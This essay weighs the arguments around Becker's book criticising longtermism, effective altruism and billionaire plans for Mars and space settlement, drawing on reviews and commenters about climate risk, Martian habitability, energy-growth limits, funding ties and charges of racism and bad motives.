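Becker writes that Ord and MacAskill are "out of step with the scientific mainstream" on what extreme climate change would do to civilisation. He thinks they fail to imagine how warming could interact with other dangers, and fail to listen to experts, even ones they contacted themselves. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change over the next century at about one in 1,000, less than 1% of his one-in-six estimate for all existential risks.

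Del Río Rodríguez replies that most climate scientists do not predict human extinction even at extreme levels of warming. He is probably right, but Becker's sentence is about damage to civilisation. Mathers warns against confusing extinction with collapse, because a lack of accessible coal might make a collapse permanent. As Mathers remembers it, Ord largely dismisses the worry about coal, while MacAskill takes it a little more seriously.

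The evidence depends on the level of warming. *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report, finds that almost all climate-economy models project a rise in average living standards at plausible levels of warming. It projects that income per person will rise by several hundred percent by the end of the century, though the costs of warming will fall disproportionately on poorer people. Some of these models appear in the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. These findings support Ord and MacAskill on moderate warming. But Del Río Rodríguez concedes that IPCC reports do not model the worst cases, which are the ones Becker is writing about.

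Two commenters on the review offer evidence about those cases:

- One cites Richards and colleagues (2023), who estimated about six billion deaths from starvation by 2100 if the world warms by 8–12°C or more. The commenter considers that much warming extremely unlikely. The commenter also thinks the estimate is far too high, mainly because it holds the area of cropland constant.
- The other has talked to people at the IPCC and reports that they expect an involuntary shrinking of the world economy in the medium term unless governments strongly curb emissions soon. This commenter partly sides with Becker, and suspects a double standard in the belief that climate experts worry much less about existential catastrophe than AI experts do.

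The second commenter also says that nobody appears to have surveyed climate experts about the chance of such a catastrophe. If so, neither Becker nor the defenders of Ord and MacAskill can know whether the two philosophers' views on it match mainstream opinion. Even a survey might not settle the question if Mitchell's objections to polling AI experts also apply to climate experts.

Mathers asks why Becker disagrees with the philosophers Ord and MacAskill, who believe they are relying on the expert consensus. The two sides may be answering different questions. Del Río Rodríguez thinks, from a quick look, that Becker's climate experts, Kemp and Watson, probably come from research on collapse, which stresses uncertainty and worst-case feedback loops. Ord was estimating the chance of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Mathers recalls that Thorstad, Becker's own expert, complained that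 Ord's estimate for climate change was far too high.

Becker's sources do not adequately support the claim. According to the discussion under the review, his footnote leads to a philosopher's blog post about MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, perhaps by mistake. A nearby note cites an article by Émile Torres, "What 'longtermism' gets wrong about climate change", for which Torres contacted "a number of leading researchers". Torres is one of longtermism's most committed opponents and chose whom to ask. The article could show that some scientists reject MacAskill's account, or that he ignored people he had consulted, but it cannot establish what mainstream scientists think. Becker needed a survey or a major scientific assessment for that.

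One participant in the discussion called Becker "at best dissembling". The footnotes suggest carelessness, but they don't show that he knew the claim was wrong.

### Can climate change outweigh extinction?

Becker also objects, independently of the footnotes, that once longtermists call a threat existential, "it's impossible to outweigh it" with any lesser threat in the present. Del Río Rodríguez defends this logic, saying that anyone who accepts the concept of existential risk must consider such a risk much worse than any disaster humanity survives.

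The commenter who proposed the settlement argument thinks they are both wrong, because a collapse that humanity survives still makes a good long-run future less likely. On this view, longtermists should count such a collapse as some fraction of an extinction. The commenter assumes a 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe that throws humanity back to pre-1945 technology. If humanity needs another 80 years to establish itself on several planets, its chance of getting there is 0.999^80, or 92%.

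After a collapse, people would have to repeat the 160-year climb from 1945 with at most a tenth of the fossil-fuel energy and less uranium and fertiliser. The commenter guesses that this would take 320 years at best, with a 73% chance of success, and 1,600 years or more at worst, with a 20% chance. On these figures, one collapse is between about a fifth and four-fifths as bad as extinction. The commenter's own range is 15–75%, but the commenter warns against taking the numbers very seriously.

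If a collapse is even a tenth as bad as extinction, longtermists should worry more about collapse whenever it is over ten times as likely. The commenter thinks it is defensible to say that extreme climate change is ten times as likely as AI killing everyone. The argument is not quite complete, because extreme warming might not cause a collapse. But it shows that a longtermist could put climate change first, as Becker wants, without giving up longtermism.

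Del Río Rodríguez finds this highly speculative, both about how hard recovery would be and about how likely extreme warming is. The commenter replies that scenarios of extinction by AI are "entirely speculative", whereas extreme warming could happen if scientists have mismeasured a couple of parameters.

### Global health and the founders' giving

Del Río Rodríguez also accuses Becker of neglecting the movement's best work in the chapter, including effective altruists' support for malaria nets and direct cash transfers, and their large personal donations. He thinks it "feels cheap" not to mention that MacAskill and Ord live frugally and give away up to 50% and 30% of their incomes, respectively.

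Members' generosity doesn't make longtermist calculations more reliable. But Becker judges the movement's character as well as its calculations. He dwells on its ties to wealthy donors and politicians, and attributes its members' hopes to a fear of death. How much of their own money members give away is relevant to whether that portrait is fair.

Del Río Rodríguez concedes that longtermism and utilitarianism deserve scrutiny and that Becker may well be right to distrust predictions about the remote future. He describes himself as an "ignoramus" on climate, and he calls Becker's left-wing framework legitimate but also "deeply, incorrigibly wrong and sectarian". Becker wants effective altruists to work on present problems and political change, because he sees nuclear war and climate change as political problems that technology alone won't solve.

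In reply, Del Río Rodríguez quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that mathematicians are not slaves to physics and that physicists who want something different should work it out themselves. The comparison is somewhat unfair because effective altruists advise governments and large donors as well as doing philosophy, so outsiders have good reason to argue about their priorities.

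## Space settlement, billionaires and the charge of bad motives

Some of Thorstad's critics rely on settlements in space to keep humanity safe, which would work only if people could live there without help from Earth. Becker thinks they can't, and several people who reject his views on AI agree with him on this. He also argues that billionaires and philosophers believe in such futures because the beliefs justify their power and ease a fear of death, and that the beliefs descend partly from racist ideas. His critics dispute this explanation much more than his physics.

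### Living on Mars

Elon Musk wants a million people on Mars by 2050, in a colony that could survive even if the supply rockets stopped. Becker calls this pure fantasy in *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, a summary of his book. In an interview with Gil Duran, *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, he pointed out that Mars has no breathable air, and that the pressure is so low that saliva would boil off the tongue of anyone outside without a spacesuit. The soil is also poisonous because it contains perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid gland. Musk has proposed melting the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons to thicken the atmosphere, but Becker says the caps hold far too little material for that.

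Settlers could deal with some of these problems at great expense. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about two-thirds of a millisievert of radiation a day on the surface of Mars, roughly a hundred times the average natural dose on Earth. That dose would not kill anyone quickly, but over decades it would cause many cancers, so people would have to live mostly underground.

Low gravity is harder to deal with, because walls can't protect people from it. Mars has a little over a third of Earth's gravity, and Becker points out that nobody knows whether a pregnancy could go to term there. If it couldn't, pregnant women would have to spend nine months in a very large centrifuge. Nobody knows how children would grow there either, and Becker doubts that anyone would keep them in a centrifuge until they were 18. *We're Not Going to Colonize Mars* presents the centrifuge as a known requirement, but in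 the interview Becker claims only that nobody has done the experiments.

Becker also thinks a million people would be far too few. Nobody can live on Mars without advanced industry, and he estimates that an economy able to sustain such industry needs between half a billion and a billion people. This is the least reliable number in his case, because it assumes that people on Mars would do roughly the work that people do on Earth. Capable robots could greatly reduce the number of people needed, so Becker's confidence about Mars depends partly on his doubts about AI.

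Manny, who rejects those doubts, still calls a Mars colony a non-starter. He cites radiation, cost, inbreeding in a small population and the impossibility of rescuing a colony in trouble. He suggests, as half-serious science fiction, that AI systems might settle Mars where people can't. Wood also thinks technology leaders are deeply naive about how easily people could support themselves on other planets. Splice Today's reviewer, a space enthusiast who had recently fallen out with the technology right, accepted Becker's points "with glumness".

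Musk's timetable has slipped since the book came out. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*, he had planned to send five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028. In February 2026 he put the first flights about five to seven years away. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes him as saying that a city on the Moon might take less than ten years and one on Mars "20+ years". *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that by July he was predicting that tens of thousands of people would travel to a Moon base within a decade, a figure he admitted was outrageous when only a dozen or so people had ever been on the Moon. The delays support Becker's doubts about Musk as a forecaster, though they don't show what engineers could do in 200 years.

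The Space Review's reviewer is concerned with that longer timescale. He accepts the problems of radiation and toxic soil, and thinks Becker's line that Mars "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti" may be an understatement. But he objects that Becker treats things nobody can do now as things nobody will ever do, like someone in 1925 dismissing the F-35 fighter jet. Becker is inconsistent about whether people will ever settle space. In a passage quoted in Dan Falk's Undark review, Becker says that nobody will do so "not now, not soon, and maybe not ever", which leaves the question open. Elsewhere he writes flatly that "We aren't leaving Earth", which his evidence doesn't establish.

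### Mars as a lifeboat

Musk calls Mars a lifeboat for civilisation in case something like an asteroid strikes Earth. Becker replies that asteroids hit Mars more often than they hit Earth. He also argues that Mars has never been as good a place for mammals as Earth was six hours after the asteroid impact that wiped out all dinosaurs except birds 66 million years ago. Fires were burning and smoke blotted out the sky, but some mammals survived, whereas none could survive unprotected on Mars for more than a few minutes. In the book he writes that if another such asteroid were coming, he would rather stay on Earth than go to the base Musk wants to build. He expects that everyone on Earth would probably die, but that everyone on Mars certainly would once supplies stopped.

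Ćirković objects that Becker judges all future settlements by one man's present plans. He says a settlement would depend on Earth at first but would almost certainly become independent later. He imagines a Sumerian engineer who knows only stone wheels and concludes that lands without the right stone will always have to import wheels. He also considers it immoral to use a mass extinction to score points against billionaires.

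The moral complaint is weak, since Musk brought up asteroids himself. The objection about time is better. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars could survive a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth, even if Earth always remained the nicer planet. But Becker is right that it would be a long time before any settlement could do this, and deep shelters on Earth would protect people from an asteroid much more cheaply.

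Ćirković also calls it "logically necessary" that the sooner the dependent phase begins, the sooner it will end. That follows only if the phase has a fixed length. Settlers who left a century later with much better machines might become independent first. He sees a contradiction in saying that people can't leave Earth while warning that the attempt will use up resources, but, as with superintelligence, people can waste a great deal of money attempting something impossible.

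### Endless growth

Jeff Bezos wants people to live in huge rotating space stations rather than on planets. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he would love to see a trillion humans in the solar system, with "a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins" alive at any time (Fortune, 2023). He also wants energy use per person to keep rising (Fortune, 2016), and argues that going into space is the way to protect Earth.

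Becker replies with a calculation. Falk reports his result that if energy use keeps growing as it has, people will need the Sun's entire output in 1,350 years, and that of every star in the Milky Way a little over a millennium later. Growth of 2.3% a year reproduces these figures. At that rate, energy use rises about tenfold each century. People now use roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 19 trillion times as much. The time needed is

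ln(3.8 × 10^26 / 2 × 10^13) / ln(1.023) ≈ 1,345 years.

In his interview with Hendrix, Becker used a rate of 3%. Changing the rate changes the dates but does not remove the limits:

| Energy use equals | At 1% a year | At 2.3% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 910 years | 400 years | 310 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,070 years | 1,345 years | 1,035 years |
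| The output of 100 billion Suns, roughly the Milky Way | 5,620 years | 2,460 years | 1,890 years |

Growth at a fixed percentage would have to stop well before the point shown in the last row, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and nobody could reach most of its stars in time.

The calculation shows that growth can't last forever, but it is a weak objection to Bezos's goal of a trillion people. If each used as much energy as the average person does today, about 2,500 watts, together they would need less than a hundred-billionth of the Sun's output. The first row even supports Bezos's case, because growth on Earth would run into trouble within four centuries, and moving into space could extend it by more than 900 years.

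The deeper disagreement is about what happens when growth stops. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)* quotes Bezos's fear of a "stasis world" with population control and rationed energy. The reviewer, who has written a book about the ethics of settling space, replies that space settlers would depend on sustainable, closed systems more than anyone else. This seems right, because someone on a space station would have to account for every litre of air and water. The first settlers would therefore live under stricter rationing than Bezos fears on Earth.

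Becker says Bezos's stations come from 1970s plans by the physicist Gerard O'Neill that proved unworkable. The plans relied on mass drivers, electromagnetic launchers that would throw material off the Moon. Becker blames the mass driver for the plans' failure, but The Space Review says this is a mistake, because nobody has ever built one at any scale. It blames the cost and difficulty of the stations and the Space Shuttle's failure to make launches cheap. This correction affects Becker's account of why the plans failed more than his conclusion that they were unworkable, since expensive launches would have been enough to stop O'Neill.

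The same review finds a less excusable omission in Becker's treatment of John Glenn, the astronaut and senator. Becker doubts that seeing Earth from space makes people wiser, and his example is Glenn, who was "implicated in the Keating Five scandal", in which senators helped a banker in trouble with regulators. Becker doesn't mention that the corruption charges against Glenn were dropped.

### Power and money

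Becker writes in his summary of the book that these futures "all involve billionaires holding total control over the rest of us". A colony on Mars, for example, would depend on Musk's company SpaceX for its supplies. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, whom Becker interviewed, thinks the idea of backing up humanity works as a "Get Out of Jail Free card" for people who would rather not deal with climate change.

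Becker's reading of Sam Altman is more strained. He told Duran that Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" really proposes that one company, preferably OpenAI, should accumulate all the world's wealth and give everyone else shares without control. He admits that he is drawing on the essay's subtext and Altman's other statements. In the essay itself, Altman proposes a 2.5% annual tax on every company above a certain size and on all private land, with the proceeds distributed to adult citizens. Altman may well want more power than he admits, but Becker presents an inference as Altman's plan.

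For effective altruism, the evidence is about money and access. Del Río Rodríguez lists what Becker cites:

- Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, put tens of millions of dollars into the movement's institutions. They included Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that served as a conference centre.
- MacAskill vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk. Court filings from Musk's dispute with Twitter contain their text messages from the spring of 2022. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, the answer was "Very much so!" Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November.
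- People with ties to the movement worked in or near government. Jason Matheny led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and then the RAND Corporation, both of which advise American policymakers. Carrick Flynn ran unsuccessfully for Congress in Oregon.
- Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement called for treating extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

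All this is good evidence that a small movement gained a lot of influence, and that MacAskill badly misjudged Bankman-Fried. It doesn't show that any of the movement's arguments are wrong. A rich donor can fund sound research, and malaria nets would work just as well if a fraudster had paid for them. But funding matters when people are asked to trust a judgement they can't check. If one donor supports many of the people who sign a statement, their signatures are weaker evidence of independent agreement.

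Becker's critics make the same mistake about him. The Space Review and Ćirković both point out that he received a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, whose founder was a billionaire in today's money. Ćirković thinks this makes it shameful for Becker to write about Silicon Valley's "kept futurists". Sloan died in 1966 and could hardly have influenced the book, but it is fair to point out the irony, because Becker wants to cap personal fortunes at $500 million. Still, neither Becker's grant nor Moskovitz's money is evidence about the soil on Mars or the chance of extinction.

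### Do they believe it?

A review on the website 3 Quarks Daily asks whether technology leaders hold these beliefs literally. Duran asked Becker a similar question, and he answered that motives are mixed but that they mostly do. He thinks they are more likely to be sincere because the beliefs are convenient, since people find it easy to believe things that justify what they already want.

This is plausible, and more generous than calling them liars, but it makes the theory hard to test. Musk's spending on rockets can be taken as evidence that he believes, while his switch to the Moon could mean either that he was selling a story or that he is a believer who has learned that Mars is difficult. SpacePolicyOnline says it is unclear how much the change was influenced by pressure from NASA, which has a contract with SpaceX for a Moon lander. His motives may not matter much to the public, because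 a billionaire can do as much damage whether or not he is sincere.

### Racism and eugenics

Becker traces the technology industry's ideas partly to racist pseudoscience. Falk, who agrees with him, reports that many rationalists appear to support "human biodiversity", the claim that races differ in ability for genetic reasons. Timnit Gebru told Becker that the obsession with intelligence in AI research resembles eugenics. Becker also discusses Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with something like a monarchy and whose admirers include Vice President Vance.

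The most notorious item is an email Nick Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996, which asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and included a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the email. But he did not reject the idea that genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, and said the question was outside his expertise. Many readers found the apology inadequate for that reason.

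Becker also criticises the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country probably has larger effects on the future than saving one in a poor country. Becker says that lives in Mozambique "matter less" to Beckstead than lives in the United States. This conflates the effects of saving a life, which Beckstead was comparing, with the worth of the person saved. Yet a donor who followed the argument would send the money to the richer country, and Becker has reason to find that repellent.

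Wood calls Bostrom's statements shocking but objects to how Becker uses them. According to Wood, Becker points to a bad claim by Bostrom about race, or by Musk about Mars, and then sets aside everything they say about AI. If Becker does this, the inference is invalid, because Bostrom's argument about superintelligence has premises that anyone can examine, and his views on race are not among them. Becker knows that this kind of inference fails, since he told Duran that the Singularity's resemblance to a religion doesn't make it wrong, but that "it looks like it's a religion and it's wrong".

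A person's record is more relevant when the public has only that person's word. Readers can't check an estimate of the chance of extinction that comes without a supporting argument, so the judgement of whoever made it matters. Racist beliefs could also affect whose interests a movement serves and who feels welcome in it. These are good reasons to tell the history, even though it doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

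Becker weakens this part of his case by saying there is little evidence that IQ "measures anything real about people". IQ scores predict school results fairly well. He could accept that and still reject claims about innate racial differences, because those claims don't follow from it.

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 shows the risk of blaming one group for another's writings. Andreessen names Filippo Marinetti among his "patron saints". Marinetti wrote the Futurist Manifesto of 1909 and later supported Mussolini, and Wood concedes that the links between the two manifestos are "blatant". But Andreessen also lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress, so his manifesto is fair evidence of his own views but not of Toby Ord's.

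### Fear of death

Wendy Grossman, who liked the book, reports that Becker puts fear of death at the core of all these movements. At a Harvard event, Becker said that billionaires pile up money because they need control to feel safe (Harvard Gazette, *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?*, 2025). He told Duran that death is "the final loss of control". He mentioned Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, as someone who has said explicitly that he finds death unacceptable.

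Del Río Rodríguez complains that the chapter on effective altruism ends in psychologising, portraying the movement's members as driven by the same fear. Becker partly concedes this. He introduced one such explanation to Hendrix as "irresponsible psychoanalyzing", though he told Duran that Ellison's remarks rebut that charge.

The explanation fits some people much better than others. Becker can cite Kurzweil's and Sandberg's own words and actions, concerning the death of Kurzweil's father and Sandberg's medallion. He has nothing comparable for most effective altruists, and wanting to protect people who will be born in a thousand years does little to help someone avoid their own death. Becker also says that he is afraid of death himself. If nearly everyone is, the fear can't explain why a few people believe in the Singularity and most don't.

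### Becker's politics

Critics question Becker's motives too. Del Río Rodríguez calls the book a familiar "leftist critique". Ćirković calls it an ideologically charged pamphlet in the service of a "radical socialist" programme, accuses Becker of stoking jealousy of Silicon Valley, and guesses that something, perhaps the rise of private space companies, terrified him into writing propaganda. This is the same kind of psychologising that Del Río Rodríguez dislikes in Becker, with less evidence. Becker's politics may explain why he chose these targets and proposes a cap on wealth, but they have no bearing on whether he is right about Martian gravity.

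Some of the errors Ćirković alleges are matters of taste, such as Becker leaving Iain M. Banks out of his account of science fiction. A more specific one concerns Peter Thiel, whom Becker mocks for saying that Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels are about the development of deserts. Ćirković replies that the greening of the desert planet is one of the saga's main themes. Thiel's description is defensible, although in the later novels the greening also destroys the habitat of the sandworms, on which the planet's wealth depends.

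Ćirković also rejects Becker's distinction between technological and social problems. He quotes Ursula Le Guin, whom Becker admires, calling technology "the active human interface with the material world", and concludes that social solutions are partly technological. This broader definition doesn't address Becker's point. Becker told Hendrix that the world already has most of the technology it needs to deal with climate change but lacks the political will.

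Ćirković's most serious charge is that Becker attacks the study of existential risk itself, when no future is possible unless people manage such risks. That premise is close to a truism, and Becker doesn't deny it. He told Hendrix that climate change is "an existential threat to human civilization", and he worries about nuclear war. He disagrees with longtermists about which dangers are real and who should decide what to do about them. Ćirković also lists runaway climate change among the realistic existential risks, so the two men are closer on that danger than either the book or the review suggests.
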